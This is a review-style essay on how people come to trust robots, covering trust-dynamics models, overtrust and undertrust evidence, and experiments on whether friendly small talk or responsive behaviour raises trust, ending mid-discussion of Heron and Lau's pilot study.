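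Performance ranks first in every column, although the experimental figure for it comes from only two studies. The row for the robot's other attributes matters most for friendly communication, because it covers the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and how human it seems. The two 2011 figures in this row don't match, since an effect of 0.47 standard deviations usually converts to a correlation of about 0.23, far more than 0.03. For performance, the same conversion turns 0.71 into about 0.33, almost exactly the correlation in the table. Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than correlations, so a robot's manner probably affects trust, even if its performance matters more.

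There is little evidence on how people's own characteristics affect their trust in robots. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues had only two experiments on human factors and warned against concluding that these characteristics don't matter. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the 2021 analysis did find significant human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction. But satisfaction isn't a fixed trait, and people may be satisfied because the robot worked well or because they already trusted it.

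How quickly a robot answers also affects trust. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, people who waited longer for answers trusted the robot less and relied on it less. Waiting time accounted for 7% of the variation in trust and 15% in reliance. The figure may be larger for reliance because someone in a hurry can stop using a slow robot without doubting its answers.

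### When failures happen

Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers had nearly always measured trust once, after the interaction. A single rating can't show whether trust was steady or collapsed and recovered.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied what happens when a robot becomes less reliable during a task. Participants could switch between modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. Drops in reliability affected their trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more closely related to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. This may be because people who have just taken control treat that decision as a sign that the robot needed help.

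In a follow-up experiment in 2013, the same group measured trust both during and after the run. When reliability dropped early, people lost trust, but the usual questionnaire at the end largely failed to detect this. Trust also showed inertia, so it did not simply follow the robot's latest performance. When the robot gave feedback on its confidence, people changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust.

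Researchers can also let people choose when to rate their trust, as in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), where participants watched a simulated robot pick up and place objects. The researchers analysed how likely people were to give a rating at each moment before or after one of the robot's actions. Ratings that cluster around an event suggest that it prompted people to change their minds. Such events are harder to identify from questionnaires given at fixed intervals.

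### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of how trust changes after each success or failure. It represents trust as a number from 0 to 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

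Each success increases a by ws, and each failure increases b by wf. So a and b are weighted counts of good and bad experiences, and their starting values represent what the person believed beforehand. The weights vary from person to person.

Suppose someone starts with a = 4 and b = 2, and counts failures double, so that ws = 1 and wf = 2.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
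| After five successes | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| After nine more successes | 18 | 4 | 0.82 |

One failure cancels most of the trust gained from five successes, and the robot needs nine more successes to regain what it lost. A failure lowers trust less when the person has more experience with the robot. If the person had seen 50 successes before the first failure, their trust would have fallen only from 0.96 to 0.93.

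The model also helps explain why a questionnaire at the end can miss an early loss of trust. Suppose two people with the same starting values and weights each see a robot fail three times in ten tasks, one in the first three tasks and the other in the last three.

| | Trust after task 3 | Trust after task 7 | Trust after task 10 | Average over the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
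| Failures last | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both people finish at 0.58, but for most of the session the first would have had much less reason to let the robot work alone. They finish equal because the model adds up successes and failures regardless of their order, so it can't represent someone who gives more weight to recent events or who never gets over a bad first impression.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats in images and were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants also had to steer with a joystick and could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so they had to look away from the steering task to check the drones' images. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers used data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and every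 tenth rating after that.

Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. An older model by Lee and Moray, which calculates trust from its previous level, task performance and failures, had an error of 0.101, and a third model, OPTIMo, had an error of 0.139. The comparison was a little unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's performance, and OPTIMo was designed to use people's behaviour as well, such as when they step in. Guo and Yang's model also benefits from frequent ratings. Its error rose to 0.085 when it had one rating every 25 trials instead of every ten.

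Some people did not fit the model well. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. An average curve for the whole group would hide these people, who may need different help from everyone else.

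### Why trust can settle too low

If a robot's success rate, r, stays constant, trust in the model eventually settles at:

long-run trust = r × ws ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

If a robot is right 80% of the time and a person counts its failures double, the person's trust settles with experience at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or about 0.67. The person then underestimates the robot's reliability by 13 percentage points, and more experience won't correct this.

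| Robot's real success rate | Long-run trust when failures count double | Undertrust |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 17 points |
| 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |

This undertrust can lead to worse decisions. Someone who is right 75% of the time on their own should rely on a robot that is right 80% of the time. If they think it is right only 67% of the time, they'll do the job themselves and make more mistakes.

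Most people in the drone data gave failures more weight than successes, but trust falling further after a failure than it rises after a success doesn't prove this. Suppose someone weighs both equally, with ws = wf = 1, and currently has a = 8 and b = 2, so their trust is 0.80. A success raises it by about 0.02 and a failure lowers it by about 0.07, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. This person will still end up perfectly calibrated. To predict undertrust, researchers have to estimate the weights rather than compare the sizes of these changes.

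The calculation also assumes that a trust rating of 0.67 means the person expects the robot to succeed 67% of the time. Participants in the drone study rated their trust and the drones' reliability separately, and Guo and Yang modelled the trust ratings. Someone could correctly judge that a drone is right 80% of the time but give it a lower trust rating because its mistakes are serious.

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Ching Guo, 2026), participants did a building task with either a person or a humanlike robot. They trusted the robot less at first, but after a mistake they lost more trust in the person than in the robot. This goes against the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and so punish their mistakes more harshly than human ones. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust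 in the person did not fully recover.

That doesn't show that people are more forgiving of robots. In the Beta model, with the same weights and the same amount of prior experience, the loss after a failure is proportional to the trust the person had before it, so a partner who starts with less trust loses less. After the repair, the gap in people's willingness to rely on the two partners also widened again in the human's favour, even though other parts of their trust in the two had become more similar.

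Undertrust may be worse in practice than in the model, which assumes that people see the result of every task. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot called SWORD that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so they did not trust it to be safe. Their caution may well have been justified, but even if engineers had fixed the fault, soldiers who didn't use the robot would have had no successes to add to a.

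Missing information can also raise trust. A searcher who never learns that a robot overlooked a casualty may count that room as a success. Suppose people notice only half the failures of the robot that is right 80% of the time. They think it succeeds 90% of the time, and if they count each failure they notice twice, their trust settles at 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 0.82. This is close to the true rate of 0.8 only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel out.

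### How people come to trust a robot too much

Even people who weigh a failure twice as heavily as a success may trust a robot too much at first. A robot that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting its first ten tasks right. If someone's trust started at 0.67, such a run would raise it to 0.88, above the robot's actual reliability of 0.80. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people who repeatedly see a robot perform well come to trust it in general. They may then rely on it for tasks they have never seen it do.

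Trust can spread to other machines too. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people a video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Afterwards, participants trusted a second device more than before, though they had not yet seen it perform its task. The second device was another vehicle for half of them and a delivery drone for the rest. A car's parking is weak evidence that a drone can fly between buildings. The study had no comparison group that watched a failure or no video at all, so part of the increase may have come from answering the same questions twice.

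The best-known evidence of overtrust is the staged fire mentioned earlier, in which every participant followed the robot. Robinette and colleagues (2016) first had the robot lead each person to a meeting room, and for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. Later, smoke filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed people to an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in. In small additional tests of other failures, the robot pointed some people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in.

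If following the robot is a sign of trust, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh a robot's failures heavily. But even with realistic smoke and an alarm, participants may have been relying on the experimenters to keep them safe, as in other laboratory studies. They may also have thought that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still know where the emergency exits were.

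In the same group's virtual maze evacuations, however, people reported much less trust in a robot that had guided them badly, and those with less trust were less likely to use it again. Nobody can be hurt in a virtual maze, so feeling safe does not by itself make people ignore a robot's mistakes. But people in the maze had an explicit choice about whether to use the robot, while those in the staged fire had to decide in a hurry with the robot already pointing the way. Under such pressure, people may follow the nearest instruction without considering how much they trust its source. The fire experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can rely on a robot too much, but weaker evidence that they trust it too much.

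A simulation by Kalluri also found high trust alongside poor performance, but it used no human data. Simulated people and robots work on tasks together, and the program raises or lowers each person's trust according to fixed rules. In the scenario with unreliable robots, average trust was 73.2 out of 100, the highest of the five scenarios, but only 33.4% of tasks succeeded, the lowest rate. Much of the high trust is explained by its starting value, which was 70 in that scenario, 50 in three others and 20 in the remaining one.

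Surprisingly, trust rose slightly even though most tasks failed and Kalluri had set each failure to count one and a half times as much as a success. This is probably because the simulated people also gain trust in other ways, including when robots communicate with them. When Kalluri varied only how often the robots communicated, this accounted for 20% of the variation in trust but almost none of the variation in task success. Communication in this simulation therefore makes people more trusting without making the team better. These results follow from the program's rules, and only experiments with people can show whether real teams behave the same way.

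### Robots that estimate trust

Models such as Guo and Yang's are meant for robots as well as researchers. A robot that could estimate its teammate's trust from its own record would not have to keep interrupting to ask. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. Some of these models let a robot estimate how much a person trusts it, while others let it estimate how far it should trust the person. For example, a robot helping to set a table might notice that someone often drops dishes and suggest that they carry the cutlery instead.

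Some of these models are deterministic and calculate trust directly from measurements such as task performance. Others, such as OPTIMo, are probabilistic and treat trust as a hidden state that the robot has to infer. OPTIMo combines the robot's performance with the person's behaviour, so its estimate can reflect both the robot's mistakes and the person taking over the controls. Vinanzi and colleagues note that robots have seldom used such models to change their behaviour during an interaction, although researchers have recently begun to add this ability.

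How a robot should use the estimate depends on whether the person's trust is accurate. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could detect an unexpected fall in its owner's trust and try to regain it. Elsewhere they describe a robot that fails to update a calendar, sending an elderly person to the doctor on the wrong day. That person would be right to start checking the robot's reminders. Reassuring them without fixing the calendar would make another wasted trip more likely.

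## What is rapport-building communication, and do people use it with robots?

Rapport-building communication is talk whose main purpose is to help partners get along. A robot might thank people, ask about their weekend or apologise, even though this doesn't make it any better at its job. The same words can also serve a practical purpose. For example, "Shall we start with the green pipes?" sounds friendly and also settles what to do next. The idea that such talk helps comes from research on people. Doctors were trying to build rapport with patients, and salespeople with customers, long before robots could talk.

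### Attention, positivity and coordination

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into three components. Mutual attention is the partners' interest in what each other says and does. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the feeling of being in step, with each person responding smoothly and predictably to the other. Rapport exists only between people as they interact, so it isn't a personality trait, although some people are better at building it.

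The components of rapport often occur together, but one can be present without another. Teenage boys trading insults pay close attention to each other without any warmth. Old friends in a heated argument may coordinate well while being unpleasant to each other. Strangers at a busy crossing avoid bumping into each other with hardly any interest in who the others are.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that attention matters throughout a relationship, while warmth matters more early on and smooth coordination matters more later. New acquaintances expect some awkwardness and judge rapport mainly by warmth. People who know each other well can disagree or criticise without harm, but they notice when the conversation stops running smoothly. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal based this hypothesis on theories of how relationships develop and did not test it by following pairs of people over time.

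They also pointed out that someone can fake warmth and interest well enough to create a feeling of rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other person's perspective. This is probably true of robots too. A programmer can easily add a cheerful greeting, but a robot that times its handovers to suit a particular person has to predict what that person will do. Warmth, which matters most on the first day, is therefore weaker evidence of what the robot can do. The rapport scale by Lin and colleagues scores warmth and coordination separately, so researchers can check which one a robot's talk has improved.

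### What pilots and surgeons learn

Formal training in non-technical skills began in aviation, after accidents in which capable crews failed to use what they knew. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was busy with a landing-gear problem. His crew had mentioned the fuel but didn't get across how urgent it was, and ten people died. NASA held a workshop on such errors the next year, and airlines began to teach what became known as crew resource management. Pilots learn to brief each other, divide the work, voice doubts and listen when others do.

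Surgeons later adopted much the same approach. Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons, a rating system from the University of Aberdeen, covers situation awareness, decision-making, communication and teamwork, and leadership. Some of these skills concern relationships between colleagues, and others concern passing on information completely.

| Skill | Example | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting others | A surgeon encourages a trainee who is struggling | Relationships |
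| Resolving conflict | A captain hears out a first officer who wants to divert | Relationships |
| Introductions | Everyone in the operating theatre gives their name and role | Relationships, and knowing who does what |
| Briefing | A captain describes the plan and what would change it | Information |
| Reading back | A pilot repeats an altitude so that the controller can catch a mistake | Information |
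| Speaking up | A nurse points out that a swab is missing | Information, though it depends on relationships |

A large part of the case for courtesy in dangerous work is that it helps people share information, which is useful whether or not it makes anyone more trusting. A junior colleague who expects a captain to snap at them may keep quiet. Courtesy matters less for reading back an altitude, which works even if the pilot and controller dislike each other.

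The case applies only partly to robots. A robot has no fear of contradicting its captain, but a person may still hesitate to question a robot that sounds confident. A robot that invites questions might help its teammate find the robot's mistakes, which could lower trust.

### A computer estate agent that made small talk

*Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) described an early attempt to build trust through small talk. Rea was a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen. Its software kept a running estimate of how close it was to the client. Each topic required a certain amount of closeness, and money required a lot. Before asking what a client could afford, Rea might remark that Boston had become expensive, which raised the estimate and brought the conversation round to prices.

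Rea's estimate of its closeness to a client was somewhat too high, because it could rise without Rea learning anything about them. For many of Rea's small-talk remarks, the software registered only that the client had answered, not what they said.

To test the idea, Bickmore and Cassell had 18 people, mostly students, look for a flat with Rea. A hidden operator ran Rea from a script that included small talk for some people but not for others. Small talk made almost no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted Rea more when it made small talk, but only about as much as introverts did. Rea then offered everyone a flat that cost 50% more than they had said they could pay, and small talk had no significant effect on how much extra they would pay. Dividing 18 people by personality and version of Rea leaves only four or five in each group, so the result needed repeating.

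Bickmore and Cassell (2005) found only weak support for this result when they repeated the test with 58 people in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*. Some participants saw Rea on a screen, and others spoke to it by telephone. On the telephone, neither small talk nor personality made much difference to trust. On the screen, extroverts again trusted the chatty version more, though the overall pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the difference came from the version without small talk, where introverts' trust was unusually high and extroverts' trust was unusually low.

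Bickmore and Cassell concluded that they had to revise their earlier finding. Rea often looked away and rarely smiled, so when it also talked only about business, it probably seemed introverted. People may have trusted Rea because it resembled them. If so, their trust had little to do with Rea's ability as an estate agent, since sharing a client's personality doesn't make an agent better at finding flats.

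### Three ways that talk could change trust

Bickmore and Cassell give several reasons why small talk might work. Strangers use it to find out what the other person knows, show appreciation, and ease into the business at hand. These reasons suggest three ways a robot teammate's small talk could lead people to trust it, each with different consequences for calibration.

What a robot says can give its teammate some evidence of its ability, as when it describes how it solved a similar problem last week or misunderstands a simple question. Trust should then rise in capable robots and fall in poor ones. But the talk has to be evidence of the ability the task requires, because a robot can chat fluently and still be bad at handling parts.

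A robot that thanks people and asks how they are can also seem to mean well. Since good and bad robots can use the same greeting, such talk should raise trust in both by about the same amount, which helps only when people trust a robot too little.

Finally, talk can improve coordination. If a robot announces where it is about to reach, the person can move their hand, and the two will drop fewer parts. The robot then deserves more trust because it succeeds more often with this partner.

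Suppose one robot completes 60% of its handovers and another completes 80%, and people expect each to complete 70%. The made-up numbers below illustrate how the routes differ.

| Effect of the talk | Real success rates | Trust in each robot | Calibration errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 80% | 70% and 70% | 10 and 10 points |
| Reveals competence | 60% and 80% | 65% and 75% | 5 and 5 points |
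| Suggests good intentions | 60% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20 and 0 points |
| Improves coordination, before people notice | 70% and 90% | 70% and 70% | 0 and 20 points |
| Improves coordination, after people notice | 70% and 90% | 70% and 90% | 0 and 0 points |

Average trust rises from 70% to 80% when the robots merely seem well-meaning and also when people notice that coordination has improved, but people are right about both robots only in the second case. When talk reveals the robots' competence, average trust doesn't change.

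Only revealed competence and better coordination can give people a reason to trust the robot's work more, but in practice people also judge its ability by its manner. In *Inspector Baxter*, a pilot study by Banh, Rea and colleagues (2015), a humanoid robot inspected products that people had assembled and criticised their work. The robot's social behaviour affected how trustworthy and intelligent it seemed. People also rated it lower when they disagreed with its verdict, regardless of how it behaved or how good its criticism was.

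### A store of goodwill

These routes concern single conversations, but teammates may work together for months. In 2020, de Visser and colleagues proposed that partners build up relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts the goodwill between them. Considerate and helpful acts add to it, and errors or slights reduce it. A person with plenty of goodwill towards a robot should get over a failure that would badly damage a newer or colder relationship. The researchers drew on studies of married couples, in which the balance of good and bad moments helps predict whether a marriage lasts.

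In de Visser and colleagues' model, partners accumulate goodwill, but they also repair and dampen trust and make explicit agreements about who will do what. The model is a theory with a research agenda, and it doesn't settle how to measure goodwill or how much a given failure should reduce it.

Whether goodwill toward a robot, or relationship equity, helps people calibrate their trust depends on how it was built. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, a failure also does less damage after a long run of successes. This is reasonable because the successes are evidence of the robot's reliability. Thanks and jokes could build relationship equity just as well, even though they are not evidence of reliability.

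The same model gives a rough estimate of how goodwill affects trust. Suppose goodwill halves the weight that people give to each failure, and the robot is right 80% of the time. Someone who used to count failures double now counts them the same as successes, and their long-run trust rises from 67% to the correct 80%. Someone who used to weigh the two equally now gives each failure half the weight of a success, and their trust rises from the correct 80% to 89%.

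### How people treat the robots they work with

This matters only if people treat robots as partners to get along with. In *Investigating People's Rapport Building and Hindering Behaviors*, Seo, Griffin and colleagues (2018) watched 36 people, half of them women, sort laundered cloths with a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall. The person held up each cloth, and the robot pointed to any dirt. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which had no dirt sensor. The robot also praised the person once, complained once that they were slow, and changed its answer twice about one cloth. Halfway through, it claimed to be overheating, sat down and started a conversation about the weather.

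Every participant said something that the researchers counted as rapport-building, with a median of 15 instances in about 20 minutes. They thanked the robot and complimented it. About 72% asked it questions unrelated to the job, and 39% told it something about themselves. But 58% ignored its thanks or other politeness at least once, and 22% were aggressive or sarcastic. One told the robot that it was only a machine and couldn't feel anything.

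Some of this friendliness was prompted, since the robot had started the conversation and its thanks and complaints invited a reply. The study also had no comparison group with a human partner, so it can't show how much ruder people are to robots. People will also answer a robot that has no face. In *You Might Like It* (Pineda, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023), 20 people built structures out of pipes with an industrial arm that made small talk. Participants responded to 77.6% of its attempts, and nine asked it questions in return.

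About a quarter of Seo and colleagues' participants tested the robot, for example by spraying a clean cloth and asking whether it had noticed. The researchers counted this as hindering rapport, because it would be rude to test a colleague this way. But it was one of the most useful things anyone did to calibrate their trust. A few trick questions could have exposed a robot with no dirt sensor, while people who politely took its word had no way of finding out. Testing can therefore make trust more accurate but harm rapport, unless the robot makes it clear that people are welcome to test it.

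#### In factories

People in a 20-minute experiment may behave as they do largely because the robot is new to them. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, visited three American factories that had owned Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen that displays a pair of eyes, for four to eight months. The researchers observed work around the robot and interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators.

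The operators, who worked beside Baxter, called it a friend or a work partner, and colleagues of one operator called it her son. The operators also wished it could make small talk, as they did with each other to pass the time. Managers and maintenance workers mostly saw it as error-prone equipment. Some maintenance workers also wanted it to speak, but to tell them what had gone wrong and how to fix it. These requests cover the two sides of non-technical skills, companionship and reliable information. The study included only three operators, though, so the contrast may partly reflect who happened to be working there.

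The operators stayed careful even though they were fond of the robot. The woman who spoke of Baxter as a "son" listened to the rhythm of its work while doing her own, and took a long silence as a sign of trouble. She sometimes wanted somebody to watch it while she went to the bathroom. She seems to have liked Baxter a great deal without fully trusting it to work unsupervised.

Baxter's eyes show how one social feature can both help and mislead. The eyes followed the robot's arms, which improved coordination by letting new employees see where it would reach next. But the robot couldn't see through them, and one maintenance worker said they made it seem smart, as if it knew what it was doing. Sauppé and Mutlu warn that social features can create false expectations, and that designers should match how safe a robot seems to how safe it is.

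#### In bomb disposal

Bomb-disposal teams have more at stake and work with robots that talk much less. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military personnel who had worked with remote-controlled robots. All but one were men, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Many had named their robots. One soldier called his Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it took explosives apart. Others described feeling angry or sad when a bomb destroyed a robot, often joking to cover it.

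None of this seems to have changed what they thought the robots could do. All of them defined a robot as a tool or machine, and they complained about its technical limits. Carpenter found that they sometimes treated robots socially but "did not use a humanlike model to assess the robots' capabilities". The soldier who coaxed Elly said he would much rather send a robot than a person to pull on something that might explode. He preferred to keep a robot he knew because each one had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and he would have to learn those of a replacement. Apparent attachment to a robot may partly be detailed knowledge of that machine, which calibrated trust requires.

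These are people's own accounts of their decisions, and a soldier may be reluctant to admit that he hesitated to risk a robot he was fond of. Carpenter herself wondered whether attachment could affect results on the battlefield. The robots also couldn't talk. Their operators drove them and saw their failures first-hand, with no cheerful voice from the robot to influence their judgment.

### Experience and expectations

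Kühne, Zhou and Fischer of the University of Potsdam argue on theoretical grounds in *Science Robotics* that people's acceptance of humanoid robots depends largely on how they experience them over repeated encounters, according to idw's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft* (2026). Voice, touch, movement and social behaviour all contribute to acceptance, and technical performance and safety alone are not enough. They also argue that human likeness can make people uneasy and lead them to reject a robot if it looks more capable than it turns out to be. A moderate number of humanlike features tends to get the best reactions.

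This is compatible with Hancock and colleagues' finding that a robot's performance had the strongest influence on trust, because accepting a robot is different from trusting it with a particular job, and watching it succeed or fail is part of experiencing it. Kühne and colleagues' warning about expectations fits what happened with Baxter. Early demonstrations had led managers and maintenance workers to expect a robot that could sense its surroundings and adapt to them. They then spent months arranging its surroundings so precisely that it hardly needed to do either. Sauppé and Mutlu think this disappointment may explain why these workers came to see Baxter as just another machine, while the operators, who knew little about the reasons for the changes, continued to treat it as a colleague.

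## Does friendly communication make people trust a robot more?

Friendly talk makes people like a robot more and feel more rapport with it. The effect on trust is less certain, because some experiments did not measure trust and others compared a friendly robot with one that was also less helpful. In experiments that varied friendliness and ability separately, the results range from a small rise in trust to one large enough to hide a robot's incompetence.

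### An industrial arm that made small talk

Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, tested small talk on a robot that looks nothing like a person. Fifty-eight people each built a structure from plastic pipes with an industrial arm, which fetched yellow and green pipes on spoken request. The arm only confirmed requests for half the participants, while for the other half it also started conversations, usually after every second request. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, wrote the arm's side of the conversation, drawing on interests the person had listed beforehand. No hidden operator controlled the arm.

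People felt far more rapport with the arm that made small talk. The published test statistic implies a difference of about two and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. All 29 people who heard small talk joined in at some point, 21 of them at the arm's first question, and together they answered 87% of its questions. Software that classifies facial expressions detected both more happiness and more contempt among them than in the other group. Talking moves the mouth, so both results may partly reflect how much people spoke.

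The chatty arm's partners also took longer to finish. They spent about as much time actively working as the other group, but both the person and the arm were idle for longer. Pineda and colleagues suggest that novelty was partly responsible, since some participants said the conversation had surprised them. The software probably contributed too. It stopped listening while the arm was speaking, so someone ready for the next pipe had to wait for the arm to finish its question.

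The rapport group was not significantly keener than the other group to work with the arm again, based on answers to two questions about a longer working relationship (p = 0.22). Boredom did not differ significantly between the groups either, although that comparison fell almost exactly on the usual threshold for significance.

The study can't show whether small talk raised trust, because the researchers measured rapport and not trust. People's behaviour can't show this either, because the arm was the only source of yellow and green pipes and everyone had to rely on it, however much they trusted it.

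Another experiment with a language model also did not examine trust. In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) gave a robot either an agreeable or a non-agreeable personality and had people work with it on a drawing task. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Paper Published in HAI '25* (2026), people liked the agreeable robot more, but its agreeableness made no significant difference to their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake. The researchers also found signs that a robot that is agreeable and open to new experiences can improve people's performance.

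### Small talk before a request for money

An older experiment did measure trust. In *How Facial Expressions and Small Talk May Influence Trust in a Robot* (Paradeda, Hashemian and colleagues, 2016), a robot called Emys told 42 students that another robot would soon replace it because of a fault in its left eye. Emys made small talk with some of the students first, and it told the story with either a sad or a joyful face. The students then said how much imaginary money they would give towards a repair.

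Trust averaged 64 among people who had made small talk with Emys first and 50 among those who hadn't, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference came from people who saw the sad face, who averaged 64 with small talk and 43 without. Small talk made no significant difference among people who saw the joyful face. The choice of face had no significant effect on its own, but this is weak evidence about happy robots because only one participant recognised the joyful face as joyful.

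The result for small talk is weaker because people rated their trust after Emys had responded to their pledges. The robot thanked those who had pledged a large amount and complained to those who had pledged less than €20. People who had chatted with Emys pledged a total of €579, while the others pledged €126, but individual pledges varied so much that this difference was not significant. If small talk did make people more generous, some of their extra trust may have been a reaction to the robot's thanks. Paradeda and colleagues recognised the problem and planned to give out the questionnaire earlier in future.

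*FIDES*, a 2017 follow-up by Paradeda, Hashemian and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 40 people and a small humanoid robot called NAO. This time, trust did not differ significantly among the four combinations of small talk and emotion. Overall, trust averaged 80.8 among people who had heard small talk and 81.6 among those who hadn't. This difference just reached statistical significance, but it is far too small to matter. Both averages were well above those for Emys, so the choice of robot may have mattered more than the small talk.

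Trust may also depend on who starts a conversation and what it is about. In *Small Talk with a Robot?*, Babel, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had 31 people talk to a humanoid robot and varied whether the person or the robot spoke first. For small talk, people had no preference. For a service task, they trusted the robot more when it spoke first, but only if that task was their first interaction with it. Perhaps a robot that raises the task unprompted seems competent. The result needs repeating, because the study was small and the effect depended on the order of the interactions.

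### A responsive robot that was also more helpful

Trust differed much more in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, a pilot study by Heron and Lau. Its 29 participants investigated the disappearance of a laboratory robot with Misty, a small social robot that ran without a hidden operator. In the first puzzle, participants had five minutes to narrow down 24 suspects. Misty had the culprit's identity but could answer only yes-or-no questions about that person's appearance. In the second puzzle, participants had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from cryptic computer logs. Misty did not have the answer and could offer only general advice.

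For some participants, Misty was neutral and mostly waited for questions. For others, it followed a responsive policy, checking what they said for signs of frustration or hesitation, encouraging them, and suggesting ways forward without being asked. The main analysis covers 24 people, 10 with the neutral robot and 14 with the responsive one. The first trust scale in the table is adapted from Charalambous and colleagues' industrial scale and the second from Schaefer's. Both are scored out of 100.

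| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, industrial scale | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, Schaefer's scale | 59 | 77 |
| Task accuracy | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Turns with encouragement | 0% | 36% |
| Turns with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Turns with unhelpful contributions | 8% | 2% |
| Turns in which the robot reasoned about the puzzle | 12% | 37% |

Both differences in trust are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not (p = 0.47). The responsive robot scored higher on trust even though it took about a fifth longer to reply, and slow replies have reduced trust in other research. However, one item on the adapted Schaefer scale had participants rate how much of the time the robot was responsive, which favours a robot built to be responsive.

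#### How firm the result is

The main analysis excludes five people whose conversations failed because the speech software could not interpret more than 60% of the turns. Heron and Lau reason that a robot that can't understand someone can't respond to them, so these sessions did not test the policy. But they acknowledge that the robot's manner might affect whether a conversation fails. If so, excluding the failures could exaggerate the effect of the robot's manner on trust.

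They therefore repeated the analysis with all 29 people. Their statistical model adjusts for people's attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers, and assumes in advance that very large effects are unlikely, so its estimates are smaller than the gaps in the table.

| Estimated advantage of the responsive robot | 24 people | All 29 people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial scale | 15 points (7 to 22) | 7 points (−2 to 17) |
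| Schaefer's scale | 13 points (3 to 22) | 7 points (−2 to 16) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. With everyone included, the best guess is still that the responsive robot gained some trust, but both intervals include zero. A robot used at work will have difficulty understanding some people, so the smaller estimates are probably a better guide to how much trust it would gain there. Pineda and colleagues also excluded five people because the speech software had difficulty with their accents.

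Assignment to groups was only partly random. When people failed to turn up, their replacements took the next available session, with whichever version of the robot was scheduled for it. The two groups had similar attitudes to robots, but seven of the 13 people with the neutral robot had used robots before, compared with four of the 16 with the responsive one. A gap that size could easily arise by chance and may not have affected trust, but full randomisation would have protected better against other differences that nobody measured.

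#### Whether the robot earned the extra trust

Heron and Lau argue that people didn't trust the responsive robot more simply because they did better with it, since overall accuracy was similar in the two groups. But with only 24 people, similar averages don't rule out a large difference. Based on the published figures, a rough 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 13 percentage points worse with the responsive robot to 25 points better. On the suspect puzzle, which people could not solve without Misty, nine of 14 succeeded with the responsive robot and three of ten with the neutral one. That difference could also be chance (p = 0.10), but it gives no reason to assume that the two robots were equally useful.

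The transcripts suggest that the two robots were not equally helpful. The responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of turns, against 68% for the neutral one, and made unhelpful contributions a quarter as often. People may therefore have trusted it more partly because they accurately judged it to be a better partner. The gap in helpfulness may be somewhat overstated, since anyone coding the transcripts could probably tell the robots apart by the encouragement. Heron and Lau also found that trust was higher when the robot expressed more empathy, but that robot also gave more help, so the finding doesn't show which of the two raised trust.

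The experiment included only two of the four robots needed to separate the effect of warmth from that of usefulness. The table below shows what the other two would score on the industrial scale under two extreme explanations of the gap between 39 and 67.

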